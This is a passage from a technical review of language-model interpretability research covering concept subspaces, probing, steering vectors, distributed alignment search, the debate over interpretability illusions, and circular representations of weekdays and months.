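For "bird", the weight vectors had cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. Vectors sampled from within one standard deviation of the mean had cosines above 0.93, as expected for vectors from the centre of the distribution. The sampled vectors also classified descriptions about as well as the original weight vectors or better. However, Zhao and colleagues tested them on all 10,000 descriptions, including those used to train the original probes, which may have inflated their accuracy.

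The researchers also used the vectors to make Llama-2-7B write joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones. Vectors sampled within one standard deviation of the mean reached an average joyfulness score of 2.98, compared with 3.02 for a single probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the mean difference. The text was somewhat more fluent than with the single probe at that probe's best setting. Vectors from wider ranges mostly did worse, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the centre of the distribution represents the concept best. But for each range they steered with the average of the sampled vectors, which should be nearly the same whatever the range because the samples are drawn evenly around the same mean. The differences between ranges may therefore be mostly noise in the generated reviews and their ratings.

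## Changing the category by editing inside the subspace

A probe's accuracy doesn't depend on whether later layers use the information it detects, so testing whether they do requires editing the activation inside the concept subspace.

### Three edits

Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the concept subspace, $\mu$ the average of all activations, and $h_s$ the activation for a second input, called the source. The three common edits are

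$$\begin{aligned}\text{add:}\quad & h' = h+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{bird}}-\mu_{\text{mammal}}),\\ \text{remove:}\quad & h' = h-P(h-\mu),\\ \text{replace:}\quad & h' = h+P(h_s-h),\end{aligned}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. In the earlier example with three animal classes, the concept subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates. Suppose one particular mammal is at $(1.3,-0.2,4.3)$ and one particular bird at $(0.1,0.8,3.6)$.

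| Edit to the mammal's activation | Result |
|---|---|
| Add bird minus mammal, with α = 1 | (0.3, 0.8, 4.3) |
| Remove the projection | (0, 0, 4.3) |
| Replace the projection with the bird's | (0.1, 0.8, 4.3) |

Addition applies the same shift to every input. It preserves this mammal's deviation from the mammal mean, but it would push an activation already at the bird mean to $(-1,2,4)$, far beyond any bird. The steering from plant to animal in WordNet used addition.

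Removing an activation's projection onto the subspace tests whether the model needs the information there. If the output stays the same, the model may still have a second copy of that information elsewhere, and if the output changes, the edit may have damaged something unrelated. Replacing the projection with one from an input in another category is usually the most informative edit, because the model produces the new projection itself. However, the model may never produce that projection together with the rest of the original activation, and the replacement also changes any other information in the subspace.

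### Measuring information by recombination

Guerner and colleagues use replacement to measure how much information a subspace contains, without training a probe. They take the remainder $r$ of one activation, combine it with projections from many other texts, and average the model's own predictions for the next word $x$:

$$q(x\mid r)=\mathbb{E}_{h_s}\big[P(x\mid r+Ph_s)\big].$$

(On the right, the first $P$ is a probability and the second is the projection.) If the remainder contains no usable information about number, this average favours singular and plural verbs equally for every remainder. Repeating the calculation with the projection and remainder swapped measures the information in the projection. Because both measures depend on the model's predictions, they reflect whether the model uses the information as well as whether it is present.

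They use these predictions to compute four ratios, each ideally equal to 1. The table gives the results for one-dimensional subspaces found with LEACE.

| Ratio | What it measures | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | concept information absent from the remainder | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | concept information present in the projection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
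| Containment | other information about the next word absent from the projection | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | other information about the next word present in the remainder | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In GPT-2 large, the projection alone carries 52% of the information about number, and the remainder alone carries 22%. The other 26% appears in neither part, so it presumably depends on how the two combine. A subspace that contained all the information would score 1 on both erasure and encapsulation, so these results fall well short of the strong linear subspace hypothesis. High stability is less surprising, since the edit affects only one of more than a thousand dimensions.

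Control was much better than one would expect from these ratios. To make the next verb singular, Guerner and colleagues kept the part of the current text's activation outside the subspace, combined it with projections onto the subspace from texts that call for a singular verb, and averaged the resulting predictions. They counted the edit as a success if the singular form became more probable than the plural. Over singular and plural contexts together, the success rate almost matched the unedited models' accuracy at choosing the grammatical form. Editing inside a subspace can therefore control a concept's value even when the subspace doesn't contain all the information about that concept.

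For French gender, replacement had a lower success rate than the model's accuracy after simple erasure. Guerner and colleagues suspect this is because the French model is smaller and had less training data. They also saw worse results for grammatical number in small English models.

They also compared removal with replacement on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. They tested whether each edit to the activation changes a classifier's star rating in the same way as the rewriting does. For BERT on a five-star scale, the cosine distance between the two changes was 0.77 with removal and 0.58 with replacement, where 0 means the same direction. For GPT-2, the distance was about 1 with either edit, so neither predicted the direction of the change.

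### Learning the subspace from replacements

So far the subspace came from labelled activations, and the intervention served only as a test. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the intervention itself to find the subspace:

1. Write down a simple causal model of the task. It might state that the model first determines an animal's class and then uses the class to choose an answer.
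2. Take a base input and a source input with different classes. The causal model gives the answer that the base should produce if it had the source's class.
3. Run the network on the base, but replace the projection onto a trial subspace with the source's projection.
4. Compare the output with the answer from step 2, and adjust the subspace by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

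Repeating steps 2 to 4 over many pairs gives one subspace for all of them. The usual score is the share of new pairs for which the edited network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

A subspace can score highly even if it contains more than the intended concept. Replacing the entire activation, for example, would often produce the desired answer, but it would also transfer every other property of the source. The RAVEL benchmark, which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, therefore tests several attributes of the same entity. If the target attribute is language, and the edit transfers it from Tokyo (the source) to Paris (the base), the model should answer that people in Paris speak Japanese but still answer that Paris is in Europe. RAVEL scores both whether the target attribute changes and whether the others stay the same.

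The second part matters because representations that look separate can still interfere with one another. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that learned features usually respond to only one concept, yet steering one often affects many concepts, even in idealized settings. Testing what a feature responds to is therefore not enough to predict what steering it will change.

### The dormant-pathway objection

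Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that replacement in a subspace can produce exactly the right output even if the network never uses that subspace for the concept. Their smallest case is a linear network with three hidden neurons. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $(x,0,x)$, and gives the output

$$y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The output therefore equals the input, which reaches it only through the third neuron. The first neuron also holds $x$, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is disconnected. The second neuron is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would strongly affect the output.

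Now let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Replacing the third coordinate gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. But replacing the component along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also gives 5:

1. The projections of base and source onto $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$, which differ by $4/\sqrt2$.
2. Adding this difference along $v$ changes the base activation by $(2,2,0)$, to $(3,2,1)$.
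3. The output is $2\times2+1=5$.

The disconnected neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the replacement adds half of that difference to the dormant neuron, which changes the output. In the unedited network, the dormant neuron is zero for every input. If we instead replace the first two neurons completely, the activation becomes $(5,0,1)$ and the output stays at 1.

Real models have many disconnected dimensions. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which computes a hidden vector and maps it back to the activation's size. In the original design, the hidden vector is four times as wide as the activation, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In an MLP layer that contributes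 almost nothing to this task, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names.

They think subspace replacement can still be useful. For the same task, they used DAS to find a direction in the main activations that does represent the position of the names, and they confirmed its role by tracing the mechanism around it. They consider such edits safer in the main activations than inside an MLP.

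Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the definition of an illusion. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition, so a search for illusions may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. They accept, however, that the examples and the discussion have advanced the field.

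The three-neuron network helps explain why the definition is hard to settle. Replacement along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 4, and replacement along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4. One can therefore describe the first two neurons as one disconnected and one dormant, or as two active pathways that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge both descriptions. They reject the second for real models because they find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two parts of the model that communicate a feature would contain a cancelling pair.

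That reply is an argument from plausibility, and it does not solve the practical problem, because a successful replacement is consistent with both descriptions. Tracing the mechanism, as in the successful case, can help decide between them.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a simpler check that compares the learned replacement with a replacement of the whole activation at the same place. Replacing the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes entirely from the network.

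Let $\Delta$ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log-odds of the source's answer with respect to the activation. For a small change, replacing the whole activation changes the log-odds by $w\cdot\Delta$, and replacing only the component along a unit vector $d$ changes them by $(d\cdot\Delta)(d\cdot w)$. If we split the space into perpendicular directions, the effects of replacing each component add up to $w\cdot\Delta$. Replacing one component can therefore raise the log-odds more than replacing the whole activation only if replacing the remaining components would lower them.

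In the three-neuron network, $\Delta=(4,0,4)$ and $w=(0,2,1)$, and the output takes the place of the log-odds. The effects along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,0,1)$ are 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the correct total of 4. Replacing the components along the first and third directions with the source's raises the output by 8, from 1 to 9, although the source's output is 5.

The largest possible effect of a single direction depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$. Relative to the whole, it is

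$$\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2\cos\theta},$$

which is 1 if the two vectors are parallel and 3 if their cosine is 0.2. The best direction lies halfway between them. Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction is the extreme case: inside the plane of the first two neurons, $w$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, so the whole has no effect while the halfway direction has a large one.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that such an objective favours directions with an excessive effect. On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, editing along the direction that DAS learned at the last layer moved the log-odds 3.0 times as far as replacing the whole activation. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. On RAVEL's task of predicting a city's language, editing along the learned direction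 in Llama-3.2-3B had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation on all 100 test pairs.

They then changed only the objective, from cross-entropy to the squared distance from the effect of changing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this brought the last-layer effect close to that of replacing the whole activation. Inside the networks, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at most of the places they examined, including some where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect. So Wu and colleagues were right that training matters, but the standard objective is part of the problem. The usual score, the share of correct answers, can fail to show these oversized effects because it does not measure how strongly the model favors the correct answer.

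### Steering with a probe at the last layer

Even a vector that encodes the right contrast can disturb other concepts. As described earlier, steering from mammal to bird also changed the total probability of animals, by an amount that depended on the text. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of side effect with a method called dual steering.

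They start from a linear probe for a two-valued concept, whose weight vector is $\beta$. Ordinary steering adds $\beta$ to the activation. But probe weights and activations belong to different spaces, as the discussion of unembedding vectors showed, so Park and colleagues first convert the activation into the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities:

$$\phi(h)=\sum_y P(y\mid h)\,u_y.$$

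Dual steering moves this average along $\beta$, and then finds the activation $h_t$ that produces the result: $\phi(h_t)=\phi(h_0)+t\beta$.

An example with three tokens shows the difference. Let "father" have the unembedding vector $(-1,0)$, "mother" $(1,0)$ and "friend" $(0,1)$. The log-odds of "mother" over "father" are $2h_1$, so the probe for gender is $\beta=(2,0)$. Suppose we steer until "mother" and "father" are equally likely.

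| | father | mother | friend | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | (−1.89, −0.28) |
| Ordinary steering | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 | (0, −0.28) |
| Dual steering | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | (0, −1.50) |

Ordinary steering almost triples the probability of "friend", which is unrelated to the change. Dual steering also lowers the second coordinate just enough to keep that probability at 0.10.

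Theorem 3.1 of the paper explains why. Suppose we want the activation with probe score $\beta\cdot h=c$ whose output distribution is as close as possible to the original one. Park and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log-ratio of the old probabilities to the new ones. Apart from a constant, this divergence is

$$\log\sum_y e^{h\cdot u_y}-\phi(h_0)\cdot h.$$

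The gradient of the objective is $\phi(h)-\phi(h_0)$. At the minimum, it must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the probe score fixed, so it must be parallel to $\beta$, which is the rule for dual steering.

The result about other concepts follows if we also assume that the tokens consist of neutral words and matched pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and that the probability of the female word relative to the male word is the same in every pair. The divergence then splits into a part for gender, which the probe score fixes, and a part for everything else, so minimizing the total minimizes the change to everything else.

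In practice $\phi$ cannot move freely, because an average of unembedding vectors must lie among them. If the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", there is almost no variation in the direction of "mother". Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps $s$, each proportional to the solution of

$$\big(\mathrm{Cov}(u\mid h)+\lambda I\big)\,s=\beta,$$

where the covariance uses the current probabilities and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the equation solvable. Each step needs a new covariance, so the method costs much more than adding a fixed vector.

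They tested it on Gemma-3-4B with contrasts such as English to French and base verb to third person, using more than 300 token pairs, and on an image–text model with contrasts such as dog to cat. Their probes were differences between means, either of the activations or of $\phi$. In one text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering towards third-person verbs gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" partway through, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". In general, dual steering better preserved the total probability of the matched pairs, the distribution over other concepts and its ranking.

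However, the advantage depends on the vector. When ordinary steering used the mean difference between activations, it often preserved the total probability of the pairs too, although the ranking of other concepts could still shift. The probe assumption also fails to some extent, since at a given probe score, activations on the dual path gave the target concept a lower probability than natural texts did. The method covers only two-valued concepts at the last layer.

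### Steering by sampling from an affine subspace

*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) models a concept with many values as a single affine subspace. Steering with points sampled from this subspace should produce varied outputs that all relate to the concept, such as sentences about different animals.

The earlier sampling test by Appapogu and colleagues works this way. It moves the activation towards a random point $s=Lz+b$ in the subspace:

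$$h'=(1-\alpha)h+\alpha s,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

They reduce $\alpha$ as the text continues, so that the concept enters early and the model can still write fluently. They sample 30 points for each test prompt. To test whether a subspace covers more than its training examples, they estimate it without some entities or without a whole category.

Steering with an affine subspace scored much higher than steering with a single direction. On days of the week, a single mean-difference direction scored between 0.55 and 1.39 out of 2 across the four models, while the affine subspace of pairwise mean differences scored between 1.71 and 1.81. On Gemma-3-1B, the affine subspace also produced more animals that were absent from its training data, 72 compared with 41.

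This is weaker evidence for extra dimensions than it appears, because the single directions lacked the offset that raised scores in the earlier comparison. For the affine methods on Gemma-3-1B, scores changed little between one dimension and sixteen. (*From Directions to Regions* goes further and uses many local subspaces, each with its own centre.)

On the larger models, asking the model to include the concept worked better overall than any edit. For days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, asking scored 1.86, against 1.81 for the affine subspace. Asking did poorly on Gemma-3-1B, where it averaged 0.98 over all concepts, against 1.59 for the affine subspace.

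The sampling test also measures a different ability from the three edits. A method could score well by producing text about any animals, as long as the samples together cover many kinds, even if it couldn't change a mammal into a bird on request.

### When one vector is not enough

The effect of a steering vector can vary widely between inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering tends to be more reliable when the individual differences agree more closely, as discussed earlier, and when the steering direction better separates the activations for the two answers.

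Both predictors have a simple geometric interpretation. In the earlier example, mammal minus fish was $(2,1,1)$ for singular words and $(2,1,-1)$ for plural ones. Adding the average, $(2,1,0)$, misses the target in both cases, and it would miss by much more if the third coordinates were 10 and −10. Separation measures a related problem, since a shift of fixed length is less likely to move an activation from one group to the other if both groups are widely spread.

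Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven types of prompt gave vectors with different directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors performed similarly on average. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the model had no consistent representation of the behaviour, linear or not.

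### Do probes and steering act on answers instead of concepts?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for such failures in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They consider concepts such as correctness, safety and social bias, for which researchers label whole answers. An answer basin is the set of continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. If a model answers "Paris" in 40% of its samples and "It is Paris" in another 30%, the basin for Paris has a mass of 0.7.

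According to the hypothesis, a direction that seems to represent correctness mainly tracks this probability mass. Correctness and probability are easy to confuse because a good model usually gives the correct answer the most probability, so Yu and colleagues separated them in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models.

They first trained probes to recognize correct answers, each on one of two selections of correctly labeled questions. The correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the first selection and much less in the second. On three multiple-choice datasets, probes trained on the first selection chose correct answers more often than a baseline that picks the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token, while probes trained on the second did worse than the baseline. This held for all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

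They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one with more mass. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, these probes picked the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline.

One steering experiment built a vector from correct minus wrong answers and added it in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B. The same vector gave the larger increase in log-probability to whichever answer, correct or wrong, had more probability mass at the start.

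These experiments show that answer mass is easy to read from activations and can lead a correctness probe to wrong answers, but they don't rule out a separate representation of correctness. In the second selection of questions, low mass predicts correctness perfectly, so a probe will learn to use it even if the activations also contain a separate signal for correctness. The steering vector has a similar problem, because the correct answer had more mass in every question used to build it. A stronger test would balance the two kinds of question during training, then check whether a probe can still identify the correct answer when both answers have equal mass.

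The results for mathematical problems suggest such a separate signal. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 worked solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Probes trained where the correct answer had more mass selected a correct solution for 78.7% of 188 test problems, and probes trained where it had less mass did so for 70.7%. If the probes had relied on mass alone, the second kind should have selected rare answers, which are usually wrong.

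The direction of causation is also unclear. A model that represents an answer as correct will tend to give it more probability, so a real representation of correctness would also lead to a correlation between probability mass and the probe's score. It could also explain why correct and wrong answers become harder to separate as their masses approach each other, since the model may lack the knowledge to answer those questions.

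The steering reversal comes from one model and two datasets, and it does not extend to every concept. Guerner and colleagues could make a singular verb more likely than a plural one even in texts that called for the plural, where the singular was initially less likely. Park and colleagues started with texts in which words of the original kind had most of the probability, and both of their steering methods still moved that probability to the target words. Both experiments edited the last layer, where the effect on the log-odds is easiest to control, and tested properties of single words. The hypothesis describes a serious confounder for judgements about whole answers, such as correctness or safety, but its subtitle, "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts", goes well beyond the evidence.

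## Categories arranged in circles, curves and regions

In a regular simplex, every value is the same distance from every other. That suits animal classes better than days of the week, since Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in order around a circle. This is consistent with a concept having a linear subspace, but not with its values forming a simplex.

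### How the circles were found

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search for concepts that need more than one dimension, without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalizes it for using several vectors at once, so it tends to cover a plane with many vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted their principal components.

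In GPT-2 small, three of the groups formed circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the 20th century, each in order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured overall intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A simplex with seven corners is reducible, because one can choose a coordinate that is zero at six corners and nonzero at the seventh. A heptagon has no such coordinate, since no line passes through more than two of its corners. On an approximate measure of irreducibility, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups.

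Engels and colleagues agree that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The seven days of the week span two dimensions when arranged on a flat circle, rather than the six they would span as vertices of a simplex, but two dimensions are enough for a linear probe to tell the days apart.

### Storing a day and adding to it

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

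They then fitted a linear probe that maps the first five principal components to a unit circle, moved the activation to another day's place on that circle, and set everything else to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one averaged −2.58, so the new answer was ahead. With the autoencoder's circle, the average was −2.01. When they applied both circles unchanged at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's still gave −2.32.

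These edits show that the model uses the circle to identify the day in the question, but it could do the addition another way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition instead of rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) showed that the model combines the month and the number in layer 18, at the last token. Transferring the result from a month question into an ordinary sum made the model print either the expected number, such as 14, or a number exactly 100 too high in over 60% of cases. Transferring the result of "6+8=" into a month question likewise produced February. Probes found no reliable circle for the answer month at layer 18; one appeared only around layers 22 to 25. The sum lay on circles with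 periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. The month circle therefore describes how the model stores the input and answer months, but not how it computes the answer.

### Why a flat circle cannot favour Monday and Thursday

Each of these tests has a single day as its answer. A flat circle is poorly suited to representing uncertainty between days, such as when a text leaves open whether a meeting is on Monday or Thursday.

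Suppose the unembedding vectors for the seven days have length 1 and are equally spaced around a circle, with Monday at 0° and each following day 51.4° further on. An activation in the same plane with length $r$ and angle $\varphi$ gives the day at angle $\theta$ the logit $r\cos(\varphi-\theta)$. Monday and Thursday can then never be the two most likely days:

1. The vectors for Monday and Thursday add up to a vector at 77° with length 0.45. Those for Tuesday and Wednesday add up to a vector at the same angle with length 1.80. The logits of Monday and Thursday therefore always add up to about a quarter of the sum for Tuesday and Wednesday.
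2. If the sum for Tuesday and Wednesday is positive or zero, the sum for Monday and Thursday is no larger, so Monday and Thursday cannot both be ahead of the two days between them.
3. If the sum for Tuesday and Wednesday is negative, Saturday has a positive logit because it lies directly opposite. At least one of Monday and Thursday has a negative logit, so it is behind Saturday.

If the seven days are the only possible outputs, the best compromise gives Monday and Thursday 15% each and Tuesday and Wednesday 20% each. Monday and Thursday thus get barely more than the one in seven they would get if all days were equally likely. Longer unembedding vectors would not help, because the activation can already have any length. But Monday and Tuesday can approach 50% each, because they are neighbours.

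Two more dimensions solve the problem for any pair of days. Give each day a place on a second circle at twice its angle, so that its unembedding vector is $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta,\cos2\theta,\sin2\theta)$. Some activation then produces the following logits, apart from a constant that all days share:

$$-c\,\big(1-\cos(\theta-\theta_{\text{Mon}})\big)\big(1-\cos(\theta-\theta_{\text{Thu}})\big).$$

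Multiplying out the brackets leaves only a constant and terms in the four coordinates. The expression is zero for Monday and Thursday and negative for every other day. With $c=10$, Monday and Thursday get 49% each.

A third circle, at three times the angle, brings the total to six dimensions. The seven days then form a simplex, and the model can approach any distribution over them, as Proposition 9 assumes.

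### Do models have the extra dimensions?

A theory of word embeddings predicts exactly these additional circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that how often two months appear near each other depends only on the time between them. Each row of the table of co-occurrence strengths is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components of such a table are cosines and sines. The word at angle $\theta$ gets the coordinates

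$$(a_1\cos\theta,\ a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos2\theta,\ a_2\sin2\theta,\ \dots).$$

The researchers found that the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them, which makes the later circles smaller. For seven equally spaced days, their formula puts at most 66% of the variance in the plane of the main circle. The other four dimensions hold at least a third of the variance, but a plot of the first two principal components would show only a circle.

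The month circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed the direct co-occurrences between months, because many other words, such as "ski", are also seasonal and carry the same information. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

Steering provides some evidence of extra dimensions in a language model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B from the mean for one day of the week to the mean for another. Probability passed through the days in between when they followed a smooth curve through all seven means, but jumped between days that are not neighbours when they followed a straight line.

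If the means lay on a flat circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would still pass through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday, so each would become the most likely day in turn. The jumps suggest that the means also differ outside the plane, although the remaining layers could produce them too.

Wurgaft and colleagues prefer the curved path because it resembles the model's own uncertainty, which tends to be between neighbouring days. For weekdays, distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between output distributions along a matching curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53 respectively. But there is no obvious reason to pass through Tuesday if the aim is only to replace Monday with Thursday.

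### Seven clusters, not a continuous ring

A curve through seven means also passes through points between them, and those points may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle also encoded the time of day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses positions between the days on the circle to represent the time of day. Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step outside the plane of the circle,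 along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. So the model uses another direction for the time of day.

Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the circle. When the two days were equally likely, the distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence was certain. (The researchers measured this at the final full stop, so it doesn't show how the model represents uncertainty about the next word.)

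When they steered around the circle at layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day's point on the circle. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw occurred only with steering close to the output. Steps are acceptable for a concept with seven separate values, but they are a reason not to assume that every point on a fitted curve has a meaning.

Gupta and colleagues also took web page excerpts that end in a weekday. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. For each excerpt, they swapped in the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven activations in the same way, as the additive model predicts, so one difference subspace works reasonably well for weekdays across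 contexts.

### A separate subspace for each region

Where differences do change with context, one could use many local subspaces instead of a single global one. *From Directions to Regions* does this with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that divides activation space into regions. An activation in region $k$ has the form

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ span its local subspace, $z$ holds the coordinates in that subspace, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training fits the centres and subspaces together, without concept labels. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new activation belongs to each region.

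The researchers fitted mixtures with 1,000 to 32,000 regions to activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with ten dimensions per region. One region in Llama covers genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy" more likely, while directions within the region separated fantasy tales from television series and detective stories. Broader concepts, such as emotions, spanned several neighbouring regions.

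They compared the mixture with sparse autoencoders on four tasks that require changing one variable inside the model. Three tasks, from the RAVEL benchmark, concern a place's continent, language and country. The fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For both methods, a supervised step selected which learned vectors to use. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes DAS, which learns one subspace for all inputs.

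| Variable | Gemma: autoencoder | Gemma: mixture | Gemma: DAS | Llama: autoencoder | Llama: mixture | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder every time, which suggests that regions are better units than separate directions. But DAS beat the mixture in six of eight cases, so these results do not show that a single subspace is inadequate.

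In Gemma, using only the regions' centres gave almost the same accuracy for continent, language and country, but for answer position, accuracy fell from 80% to 39%. So the three categorical attributes depended mainly on which region an activation was in, and the centres of those regions could lie in a common subspace.

Steering towards a centre roughly doubled the autoencoder's median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at layer 8. Some of this advantage may come from moving towards a fixed point instead of adding a direction, since an offset also helped in the tests of affine subspaces.

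The researchers also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of the mixture's decomposition, measured by length, and 29% of the autoencoder's, but the criteria for interpretability differed. People judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a theme for the mixture's local part, while a language model judged whether the published description of each autoencoder feature fitted the text.

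### Sums of convex regions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose another geometry of regions for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Their proposal is based on attention, which combines information from different patches. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The output therefore lies in the vectors' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The layer adds the outputs of several heads, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls, the set of all points formed by adding one point from each hull.

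The earlier triangular prism for animal class and number is the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a segment. The additive model gives only the prism's six corners, while the Minkowski sum also includes every point between them. In an image of a rabbit, one hull might contribute the animal, another the colour brown and another a fluffy texture. A hull can also be a shape other than a simplex, such as a heptagon with a corner for each day of the week.

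If this Minkowski representation hypothesis is right, a value is a corner or a region instead of a direction. Steering towards it then has a natural end point, and going further pushes the activation outside the range the model normally produces. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is why very strong steering stops working or backfires.

They tested the hypothesis on the image model DINOv2. As a baseline, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary vectors, eight active per patch. It explained over 88% of the variance. They compared it with archetypal analysis, which describes each patch as a weighted average of a few extreme points and corresponds to a single hull. With about ten such points per image, archetypal analysis matched or exceeded the autoencoder's accuracy.

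This comparison favours archetypal analysis, because its ten points are fitted to one image, while the autoencoder uses the same dictionary for all images. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, and projecting the patches onto their first nine principal components would reconstruct them at least as accurately. The result therefore mainly shows that the patches of one image vary in few dimensions, and is weaker evidence that they form convex hulls.

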